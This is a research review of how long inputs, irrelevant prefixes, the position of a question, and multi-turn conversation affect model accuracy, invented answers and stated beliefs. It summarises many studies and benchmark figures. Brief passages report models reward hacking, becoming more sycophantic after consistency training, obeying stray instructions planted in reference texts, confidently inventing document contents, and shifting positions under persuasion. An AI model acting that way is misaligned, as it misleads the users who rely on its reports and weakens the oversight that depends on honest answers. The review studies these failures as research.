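The method normally requires exact pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. Gautam and colleagues explain that *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) relaxes this requirement by using reinforcement learning. *Position* (2026) sets out a general framework in which a developer specifies how two inputs are related and how their outputs should be related. Its worked example is sycophancy, but it also lists drift over a long context among the problems the framework could address, so irrelevant prefixes would fit too.

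However, a model can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Their explanation is that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that varies between versions of a prompt and to strengthen behaviour that is stable.

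Different starting models may explain why this result seems to contradict the reduction in sycophancy that Irpan and colleagues found. Africa and Mani began with models they had made sycophantic, whereas Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary ones and state that the method assumes good behaviour on clean prompts. The same limitation would apply to irrelevant prefixes. If a model answers a question wrongly on its own but correctly after a prefix, as in the vowel example, training for consistency would teach it to give the wrong answer in both cases.

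### Training with irrelevant context

*Learning When Not to Listen* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to training for prefix invariance. Its method, SPAR, splits a training text into a distant part, F, and a recent part, L. It then makes a second copy that keeps L unchanged but reorders chunks of F to give F′. The model processes both copies and learns to make the same predictions for L.

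Applied everywhere, this would teach the model to ignore distant text even when it matters. SPAR therefore applies the rule only to a token xₜ that passes two tests:

p(xₜ | recent text only) ≥ a

log p(xₜ | full text) − log p(xₜ | recent text only) ≤ b

The first test requires the token to be predictable from nearby text. The second requires that the full text add little. Together they are a practical substitute for the formal condition of irrelevance, with the model's own probabilities in place of an ideally informed reader's. The training loss is then

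L = ordinary prediction loss + λ · average KL( p(· | F, L) ‖ p(· | F′, L) ),

where KL measures the distance between two distributions, the average covers only the selected tokens, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. (The L inside the brackets is the recent text.)

Zhu and colleagues continued training five base models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, with and without SPAR, using equal compute. On RULER, a set of 13 artificial long-context tasks, SPAR raised the average score by 0.3 to 3.4 points. The selection rule accounted for much of the gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement was 1.69 points with the rule, 0.74 when SPAR chose tokens at random, and 0.34 when it applied to every token. This fits the theoretical objection that enforcing invariance on every token would sacrifice useful context.

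They also ran a paired test on 256 prompts, changing irrelevant distant text in one condition and the decisive fact in the other. SPAR tended to make the model steadier when the irrelevant text changed and more responsive when the decisive fact changed. However, SPAR's training copies contain reordered text from the same sequence, not newly inserted material, and the researchers did not measure INS or WTD. SPAR also has not been shown to work on large models fine-tuned for conversation, which may be less stable.

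A simpler approach is to include distracting text in the training examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, reports that adding documents that lacked the answer cut scores on factual questions by a relative 30–40%. The documents were related to the questions, which makes them a harder test than random text. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. The developers had already added artificial long texts to the training data, which improved results on standard long-context benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues likewise found that training on arithmetic problems containing strongly distracting text improved performance, including on kinds of problem outside the training set.

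Such training can also lower performance. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples with distracting text, and scores fell in most conditions. They attribute this to the models losing abilities they already had. Reinforcement learning worked better, particularly with an extra reward for picking out the useful information before answering. With random documents, the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B was 45.5 before training, 32.1 after fine-tuning, 46.2 after reinforcement learning for correct answers, and 47.6 with the extra reward. The best result was only about two points above the score before training.

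*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies a related failure, in which a model obeys stray instructions, such as an editor's comment, in a reference text instead of treating them as part of the material. Larger models often did worse, by up to 30 points. Reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5%.

These training studies mostly report average scores, not the stability of individual answers. A direct test of stability would measure INS and WTD before and after training, using prefixes absent from the training data, and check that the model still responds to relevant evidence.

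## Experiments on length, position and long documents

A model can fail on a long document in three ways. It may not find the passage that contains the answer. It may find the passage but use it badly, for instance by copying the right figures but adding them up wrongly. It may also invent an answer when the document contains none. A lawyer who asks for the notice period in a 300-page contract could get a wrong answer for any of these reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

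If the evidence is in the document, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = P(found) · P(right | found) + P(not found) · P(right | not found)

The last term covers lucky guesses and knowledge from training. An accuracy score measures only the left side, so it cannot show whether a model has trouble finding evidence or using it. The formula does not cover invented answers, because a test can detect them only if it includes questions that the text does not answer.

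### Length when the evidence is easy to find

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to keep P(found) close to 1 while varying the context length. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The problems came from school mathematics (GSM8K), a general-knowledge exam (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), and a simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact copies.

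With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2 points. Failure to find the evidence can therefore explain only a small part of the loss.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. In one problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the model had to find x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer. At 30,000 spaces, Llama's score fell by 7 points on GSM8K and 48 on the sums, while Mistral-7B's fell by 30 on GSM8K.

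They then masked the filler completely, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The filler still took up positions in the sequence, which kept the evidence and the question far apart. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama, no filler (%) | Change | Mistral, no filler (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
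| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

One objection to the recitation test is that a model that can copy the evidence when asked may not have located it while solving the problem. Masking also answers this objection, because it left the model nothing else to attend to.

In another condition, the spaces came before the evidence, which was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. This arrangement removes the distance between evidence and question but lets attention spread over the spaces, while masking prevents that spread and keeps the distance. Accuracy fell in both conditions, so neither distance nor diluted attention fully explains the loss. Part of the masking loss may occur because the input is unusual, since models don't normally train on text with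 a 30,000-token gap. On HumanEval, Llama's accuracy fell by 50 points with masking but only 19.4 with spaces.

The study also tested three larger commercial models with 30,000 spaces between evidence and question. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU, and both models kept perfect scores on the sums. Claude lost 6.0 points on GSM8K and 67.6 on MMLU. The Claude results are less certain because the paper gives identical figures for it on the other two tasks, which suggests a copying error. The study shows that length alone can seriously reduce the accuracy of small models of its time, but its evidence on large ones is mixed. It also reports average accuracy, which can hide flips on individual questions.

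Du and colleagues propose a remedy with three steps:

1. Ask the model to recite the relevant evidence from the long input.
2. Put the recited evidence and the question into a new, short prompt.
3. Have the model answer from the short prompt alone.

This method raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, with about 26,000 tokens of essays, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a question-answering task from RULER. The method helps only when the model finds the right evidence but uses it badly. If the model recites the wrong passage in the first step, the short prompt won't contain the right one.

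### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

Reasoning before answering made models steadier in the pseudo-word experiments, but irrelevant text can make them reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, presented both alone and after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
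|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Shorter reasoning did not always reduce accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash showed the largest cut in reasoning, 74%, when it answered a GPQA science question after an unrelated one in the same chat, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When gpt-oss-120b answered GPQA questions after the Shakespeare text, it reasoned 66% less and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. On a sample of 30 olympiad problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

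The models did not seem confused by the plays. The researchers read the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, and found at most a brief remark that the plays were irrelevant. The main difference was that the model skipped much of its checking after it reached its first candidate answer. On a set of easier problems, adding the plays made the reasoning 12.4% shorter up to that answer and 36.1% shorter after it.

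To test whether the context caused this, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue the same text with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 irrelevant tokens, and 46% with 16,000. It also gave the same partial solutions higher confidence ratings when irrelevant text was present. Since the reasoning so far was identical, only the prompt can explain these differences.

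Extra checking helped more when the irrelevant text was removed. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the reasoning that Gemma 4 had produced with the plays in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays were kept and to 71.8% when they were removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone.

Prompting gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort didn't solve the problem. It still reasoned about half as much after the plays as without them. Fine-tuning a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text restored the length of its reasoning but not all of its accuracy. Accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% after 32,000 irrelevant tokens, so skipped checks explain only part of the loss.

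Lee and colleagues observed longer reasoning, which is compatible with Rodionov and colleagues' finding because the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues varied how similar the distracting text was to the question, while Rodionov and colleagues compared plainly unrelated text with no added text. A model may put more effort into text that could be relevant, and less into the whole problem when the text is obviously irrelevant, though nobody has yet explained why the second effect would occur.

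### Distracting text in long inputs

*Context Rot*, an earlier report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that performance falls with length on simple tasks. The report was published by Chroma, which sells software that finds relevant passages so that a model need not read everything. Chroma therefore benefits commercially if long contexts look unreliable. But it released its code, and the later academic studies point the same way.

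The main experiment hid one sentence, called the needle, in a long text and asked a question about it. The needle and question stayed the same while the text grew, so the task itself did not get harder. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question's wording was less similar to the needle's. When the text was short, the better models could answer even the less similar questions.

The researchers also added distractors, sentences on the same topic that do not answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a college professor's advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. When unsure, Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both responses miss the right sentence, but the confident wrong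 answer also misleads the user about what the text says.

Hong and colleagues placed the needle at 11 positions and found no notable effect of position, which is surprising given earlier research.

### Position

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), an early study of position, found that models answering questions from several documents used information in the middle of the context less than information at either end. The Needle in a Haystack test, from the same year, varied the depth of a single hidden fact. RULER (2024) added harder tasks, such as tracking a variable through a series of assignments or combining scattered pieces of information.

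Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, applied the same idea to reasoning. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the pseudo-word experiments.) Their method, Context Rot Evaluation, varies three things independently:

- **Position:** the question comes either at the end of the input or in the middle, with filler on both sides.
- **Filler:** the surrounding text consists of other mathematics problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news.
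- **Length:** the input has about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens.

This design moves the whole question, whereas *Lost in the Middle* moved the evidence. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in points, when the question moved from the end to the middle at 64,000 tokens. The researchers tested the four newer models only with mathematics problems as filler.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Ordinary prose |
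|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −54 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −50 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −18 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −34 | not tested |

The drops are too large to be mainly due to chance, but the smaller figures are uncertain. Each condition has only 50 questions, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Of the 27 changes measured with worked solutions across all lengths, six were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the test among unanswered problems was repeated with a different random seed, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in the middle position rose from 76% to 90%.

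Position alone does not explain the table, because three of the five models tested in ordinary prose did as well in the middle as at the end. Among the original five models, 76% of the wrong answers from the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end, where many matches were coincidences between small whole numbers. The models were often solving a filler problem instead of the intended one. A question usually stands out as the one to answer when it comes at the end, but not when it is in the middle of many other unanswered questions.

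Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions might describe the effect better than position. Results from repeating the question at the end support this reading. At 8,000 tokens, the repetition brought all nine models to within 4 points of their usual accuracy for questions at the end, so they could still do the mathematics. At 64,000 tokens, it fully restored accuracy in two of the four models tested, while Qwen 2.5-7B stayed 10 points below its normal score and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points below.

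The result is still useful in practice because a spreadsheet of customer questions or a lesson transcript contains many questions, and a user may want only one answered. The newer models mostly kept their accuracy when the filler problems had worked solutions, but all four models lost accuracy at every length tested when the problems were unanswered. A user can lower the risk by putting the request at the end or repeating it there.

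Hong and colleagues may have found no position effect because their question named what to look for and only the needle moved. *Not All Needles Are Found* also moved the facts within the text and found that the effect of position depended on the model. Gemini-2.5-flash and Deepseek-v3.2-chat extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth. Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy on inferences fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered towards the end.

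### What benchmarks and releases leave out

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also checked whether existing benchmarks could detect such failures. None of the 11 they audited controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. Needle in a Haystack and RULER vary position, but mainly for retrieval. Six others, including LongBench and SCROLLS, use natural documents and leave the evidence wherever it occurs. A model that fails only in the middle of a text can get the same average score as one that fails equally often at every position.

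The team then looked at how four developers presented their flagship models in spring 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The main results tables had none of the 28 possible entries for seven families of long-context tests. Four long-context results appeared elsewhere, in tables for base models or small experimental ones. For seven agent and coding tests, 20 of 28 possible entries were present.

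Buyers comparing the four Chinese models in the audit would have learned little about long inputs from the headline tables. This does not prove that developers have stopped publishing long-context results, because the audit covered only those four releases, as they stood on 10 May 2026, and its list of tests omitted MRCR and GraphWalks, which American developers use.

### Invented answers about long documents

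Most of these tests use questions about something that is in the text, so they provide little evidence about invention. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured invention directly, processing 172 billion tokens. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, uses templates to generate documents from a database of fictional facts. Because the database lists everything in the documents, a program can grade the answers without a human or a judge model. Some questions are about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document omits. Any specific answer to these questions is an invention.

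The study tested 35 models with public weights at four temperatures, with eight runs per setting. All 35 were tested with about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also with 128,000, and 11 also with 200,000. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions for which a model invented an answer, at whichever temperature produced the fewest invented answers.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
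|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |
| Median of the 11 models tested at every length | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

Roig describes a steep rise with length, from 1.19% for the best model at 32,000 tokens to more than 10% for every model at 200,000. Part of that contrast arises because GLM 4.5, the best model at the two shorter lengths, was not tested at 200,000. Among the 11 models tested at every length, the median hardly changed up to 128,000 tokens and then almost doubled at 200,000. For a typical model in this group, a test at 128,000 tokens would give little warning of the later rise. GLM 4.6 is the clearest example, since it ranked fifth of 26 in overall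 accuracy at 128,000 tokens and last of 11 at 200,000.

The results also show that finding facts and not inventing them are different abilities. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91.5% and 90.2% of the questions whose answer was in a single document. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 49.5%. A test with only answerable questions would not reveal this difference.

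Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy also fell on questions that required counting, adding or comparing across documents, from 93.1% at 32,000 tokens to 60.7% at 200,000. That decline overstates the effect of length, because longer inputs contain more documents to combine, which makes the task harder.

Setting the temperature to zero, as is often advised for factual work, did not reliably prevent invention. Higher temperatures produced fewer inventions in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware. They also made models less likely to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at temperature zero and in 2% at temperature 1.

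These rates cover only open models available in late 2025. The template documents are also tidier than most real files. The comparison between lengths is more likely than the exact rates to hold for other models and real files.

### Instructions not to invent

*Not All Needles Are Found* tested the effect of telling a model not to make things up. The researchers used four models, with Honoré de Balzac's novel series *La Comédie humaine* as the long text. They inserted new facts about fictional characters, so that the models could not answer from memory, and asked 30 questions at a time. In one version of the prompt, they asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. In the other, they also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and ended with "Don't make it up."

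The table shows the results when the text filled each model's stated maximum, from 128,000 tokens for Deepseek-v3.2-chat to a million for Gemini-2.5-flash. Faithfulness is the share of questions about absent facts for which the model invented nothing.

| Model | Facts extracted, standard prompt (%) | With the instruction (%) | Faithfulness, standard prompt (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
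| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99 | 97 | 86 | 86 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89 | 72 | 73 | 90 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 68 | 67 | 78 | 77 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99 | 97 | 84 | 87 |

The instruction changed only ChatGPT-5-mini's results much. The model invented less, but it also began to report facts as missing when they were in the text, and its score on questions that required an inference fell from 88% to 68%. The other three models lost at most two points on extraction, and their faithfulness barely improved.

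In a further test, ChatGPT-5-mini with the instruction extracted none of the ten facts clustered around the middle of a full context. The researchers take this as evidence of a structural weakness. However, they ran only one quiz for each arrangement of facts, and the model answered all the questions in one reply, so a single decision to treat the facts as missing could explain all ten failures.

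The instruction's value depends on how often users ask about things the text doesn't contain. For ChatGPT-5-mini at full length, it prevented 17 invented answers per 100 unanswerable questions but lost 17 correct answers per 100 answerable ones. If all errors count equally, it helps only when more than half of the questions have no answer in the text.

### Errors a reader does not check

Many people give a model a long document because they don't intend to read it themselves. Without reading it, they can't tell when the model has invented a clause or wrongly reported that one is missing, and the tone and length of a reply don't reliably reveal the error.

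Suppose a reader asks ChatGPT-5-mini 100 questions about a document at its full length and tells it not to invent answers, and the text answers 90 of them. At the rates above, the model would correctly report about nine of the other ten answers as missing, but it would also fail to extract about 25 of the 90 that are present. If it reported all of those as missing too, roughly three out of four "not mentioned" replies would be false. The reader might then wrongly conclude that a lease has no break clause, or that a medical record mentions no allergy.

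Invented facts are also easier to catch than false reports of absence. If the model quotes a passage, the reader can quickly search for it and check that it exists. To confirm that something is absent, the reader has to search the whole document, often for wording they can't predict. Asking for quotations, as in the recitation remedy, therefore helps against invented facts but not against false reports of absence. For important questions, the reader could have the model search the document again in smaller parts, since the instruction harmed ChatGPT-5-mini's performance much less at shorter lengths.

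### Current scores from developers

The scores developers report for newer models are much higher, but they measure a narrower range of failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, includes results on the company's own version of MRCR. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, gives the GraphWalks results from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The table compares each model with an earlier one from the same company. The GraphWalks scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and extra items.

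| Test | Input length (tokens) | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles | 256,000–512,000 | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | 512,000–1 million | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 |

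In MRCR, the input is a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. This tests whether a model can find the right passage among similar ones, which is harder than finding a single odd sentence but requires little reasoning once the passage is found. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, suggested that with these scores OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting challenges of long contexts. His suggestion seems fair if it is limited to finding evidence.

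In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of connections between randomly named points and must name the points that can be reached in a certain number of steps. It has to find the relevant connections and combine them correctly, and the test cannot separate errors in finding evidence from errors in using it. Hong and colleagues point out that a longer input also means a larger graph. Some of the fall from 91.1 to 79.4 may therefore be due to a harder problem.

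Neither test is designed to measure whether a model invents information. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the benchmark appears to cover false statements about the model's own capabilities rather than about the contents of documents. The company gives each model's best score at any reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a faster setting may get worse results.

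*Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) recommends that developers report accuracy for each combination of length and depth, results on several kinds of task, and the length at which performance clearly begins to fall. OpenAI's results for two length ranges show that GPT-5.6 Sol performed much worse beyond 512,000 tokens, but they do not show whether the position of the passage mattered. Even all the recommended results would not detect invented answers unless some of the questions had no answer in the text. Roig's method could supply such questions at any length, because the database behind the documents shows exactly what they leave out.

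## Simulated conversations: how earlier turns change later answers

A document is complete before a model starts to answer questions about it, but the context of a conversation also includes the model's own earlier replies, which it wrote before the user's later messages arrived. A wrong guess in the second reply stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. Researchers study such effects with simulated conversations, in which a program or another model supplies the user's messages. This lets them run a conversation many times and change one part of it.

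Some experiments keep the final request fixed and vary the turns before it, while others keep the task fixed and vary how the user presents it. The earlier turns may be irrelevant to the answer, or they may contain facts that should change it.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

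Each simulated conversation runs as follows:

1. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It knows the whole instruction and reveals the first shard.
2. The model under test replies as it likes. Nobody tells it that more information is coming.
3. If the reply contains an attempt at an answer, the system extracts and grades it.
4. The simulated user picks the shard that best fits the conversation, rephrases it lightly and sends it.
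5. The conversation ends when an answer is right or no shards remain.

Laban and colleagues compared these conversations (Sharded) with two single-message versions of each task. One gives the original instruction (Full), and the other lists all the shards as bullet points (Concat). They ran each of 15 models ten times on each version of each task, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Across six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, in Sharded than in Full. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average in Full.

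| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The models kept 95.1% of their Full performance in Concat, which uses the same shards, so rewording explains little of the loss. Every model lost between 34% and 50%, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into even two messages made results much less reliable.

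### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the fall into a loss of ability, which they call aptitude, and a loss of reliability. For each instruction, they take the scores from the ten runs and calculate

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by an average of 16% from Full to Sharded, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's best and worst sharded runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that the models mainly became less reliable and lost little ability.

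That conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Four of the six tasks allow only a right or a wrong answer. With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model gets the full aptitude score of 100 on such a task if it succeeds just twice. If its chance of success on a problem falls from 95% to 50%, its expected aptitude stays at about 99 or above, while its expected unreliability rises from about 12 to about 98, so nearly the whole loss counts as unreliability. The result does show that the models could still solve most tasks some of the time, so trying again can help.

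Random token sampling is not the main source of the variation. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with Full instructions. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still 29.7 points when both GPT-4o and the simulated user ran at temperature zero. Even at that setting, outputs can differ slightly between runs, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

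Laban and colleagues trace the failures to several behaviors. Models propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. They also give too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. Long replies add to the problem because they contain more assumptions, and the two reasoning models' replies were 33% longer than the others'. Translation does not require models to revise earlier answers, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence document about as well when the user sent it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once.

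*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the problem to models misreading the user's intent, not to a lack of capability. The two explanations overlap, since guessing at requirements the user has not yet stated is one way to misread intent. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models with rewards for accuracy and for abstaining, to discourage them from answering too early.

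### Why this is not a pure invariance test

The text added in an invariance test is irrelevant, but the earlier turns of a sharded conversation carry most of the information the model needs. Write s₁ … sₙ for the shards and r₁, r₂ and so on for the model's replies. The experiment then compares

P(right | s₁ s₂ … sₙ) with P(right | s₁, r₁, s₂, r₂, …, sₙ)

The user supplies the same facts in both cases, so an ideal model would do equally well by the end. But in the simulated conversation, the facts are spread over several messages, the model has to respond before it has them all, and its own replies become part of the context. Any of these changes could lower the score.

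An extra condition called Recap comes closer to an invariance test. After the sharded conversation, the user restates every shard in one last message, so that message contains everything the model needs. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| Model | Concat | Sharded | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

Since the last message is complete, the gap of 14 to 18 points between Concat and Recap must come largely from the turns before it. The gap probably understates the effect of those earlier turns. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that a conversation is scored by its best attempt, and that Recap allows several attempts while Concat allows one. Based on the same comparison, they advise users to put all the requirements into one message and start a new chat when a conversation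 goes wrong.

The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged concerns about "dated models" but judged that the conclusions still applied. A retest of models from GPT-5 onward supports that judgment. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average fall shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new comparison as one with Concat, and the original fall measured that way was about 36%.

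### Conversations and reading that change opinions

All these tasks have a right answer or a reference to grade against, so a lower score is clearly a failure. Changes in a model's opinions are harder to judge. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model a question, let its context accumulate, and asked the same question again. They measured stated beliefs, usually as a choice between two opposing statements. They also measured behaviour, with a task in which each available action implied a position.

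In two conditions, another model tried to change the tested model's position through debate or persuasion. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and another refuse. In the other two conditions, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a topic online, and nobody tried to persuade it. The questions were 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage for behaviour. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on relevant facts.

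| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
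| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated beliefs in the first few rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. When the models read political texts, their stated beliefs tended to move towards the politics of the text. The movement was larger for conservative texts, probably because the models' initial answers leaned progressive and so had more room to move in a conservative direction.

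These percentages are not error rates, because an argument about a moral dilemma is relevant to it, and a reasonable person might change position after hearing a good one. Some changes may be improvements. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the risky requests, which made Claude more likely to convince the other model that the requests could be harmful.

Some of the changes may also be due to chance. GPT-5's stated beliefs about politics changed only 1.7% of the time after research, so its answers to those questions must be fairly stable, and the 13.5% rate after reading is probably a real effect. The evidence on behaviour is weaker, because GPT-5, Gemini and Grok each changed their behaviour about as often after reading as after research. This could happen if the models' choice of action varies from run to run. Asking each question twice with nothing in between would measure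 that variation.

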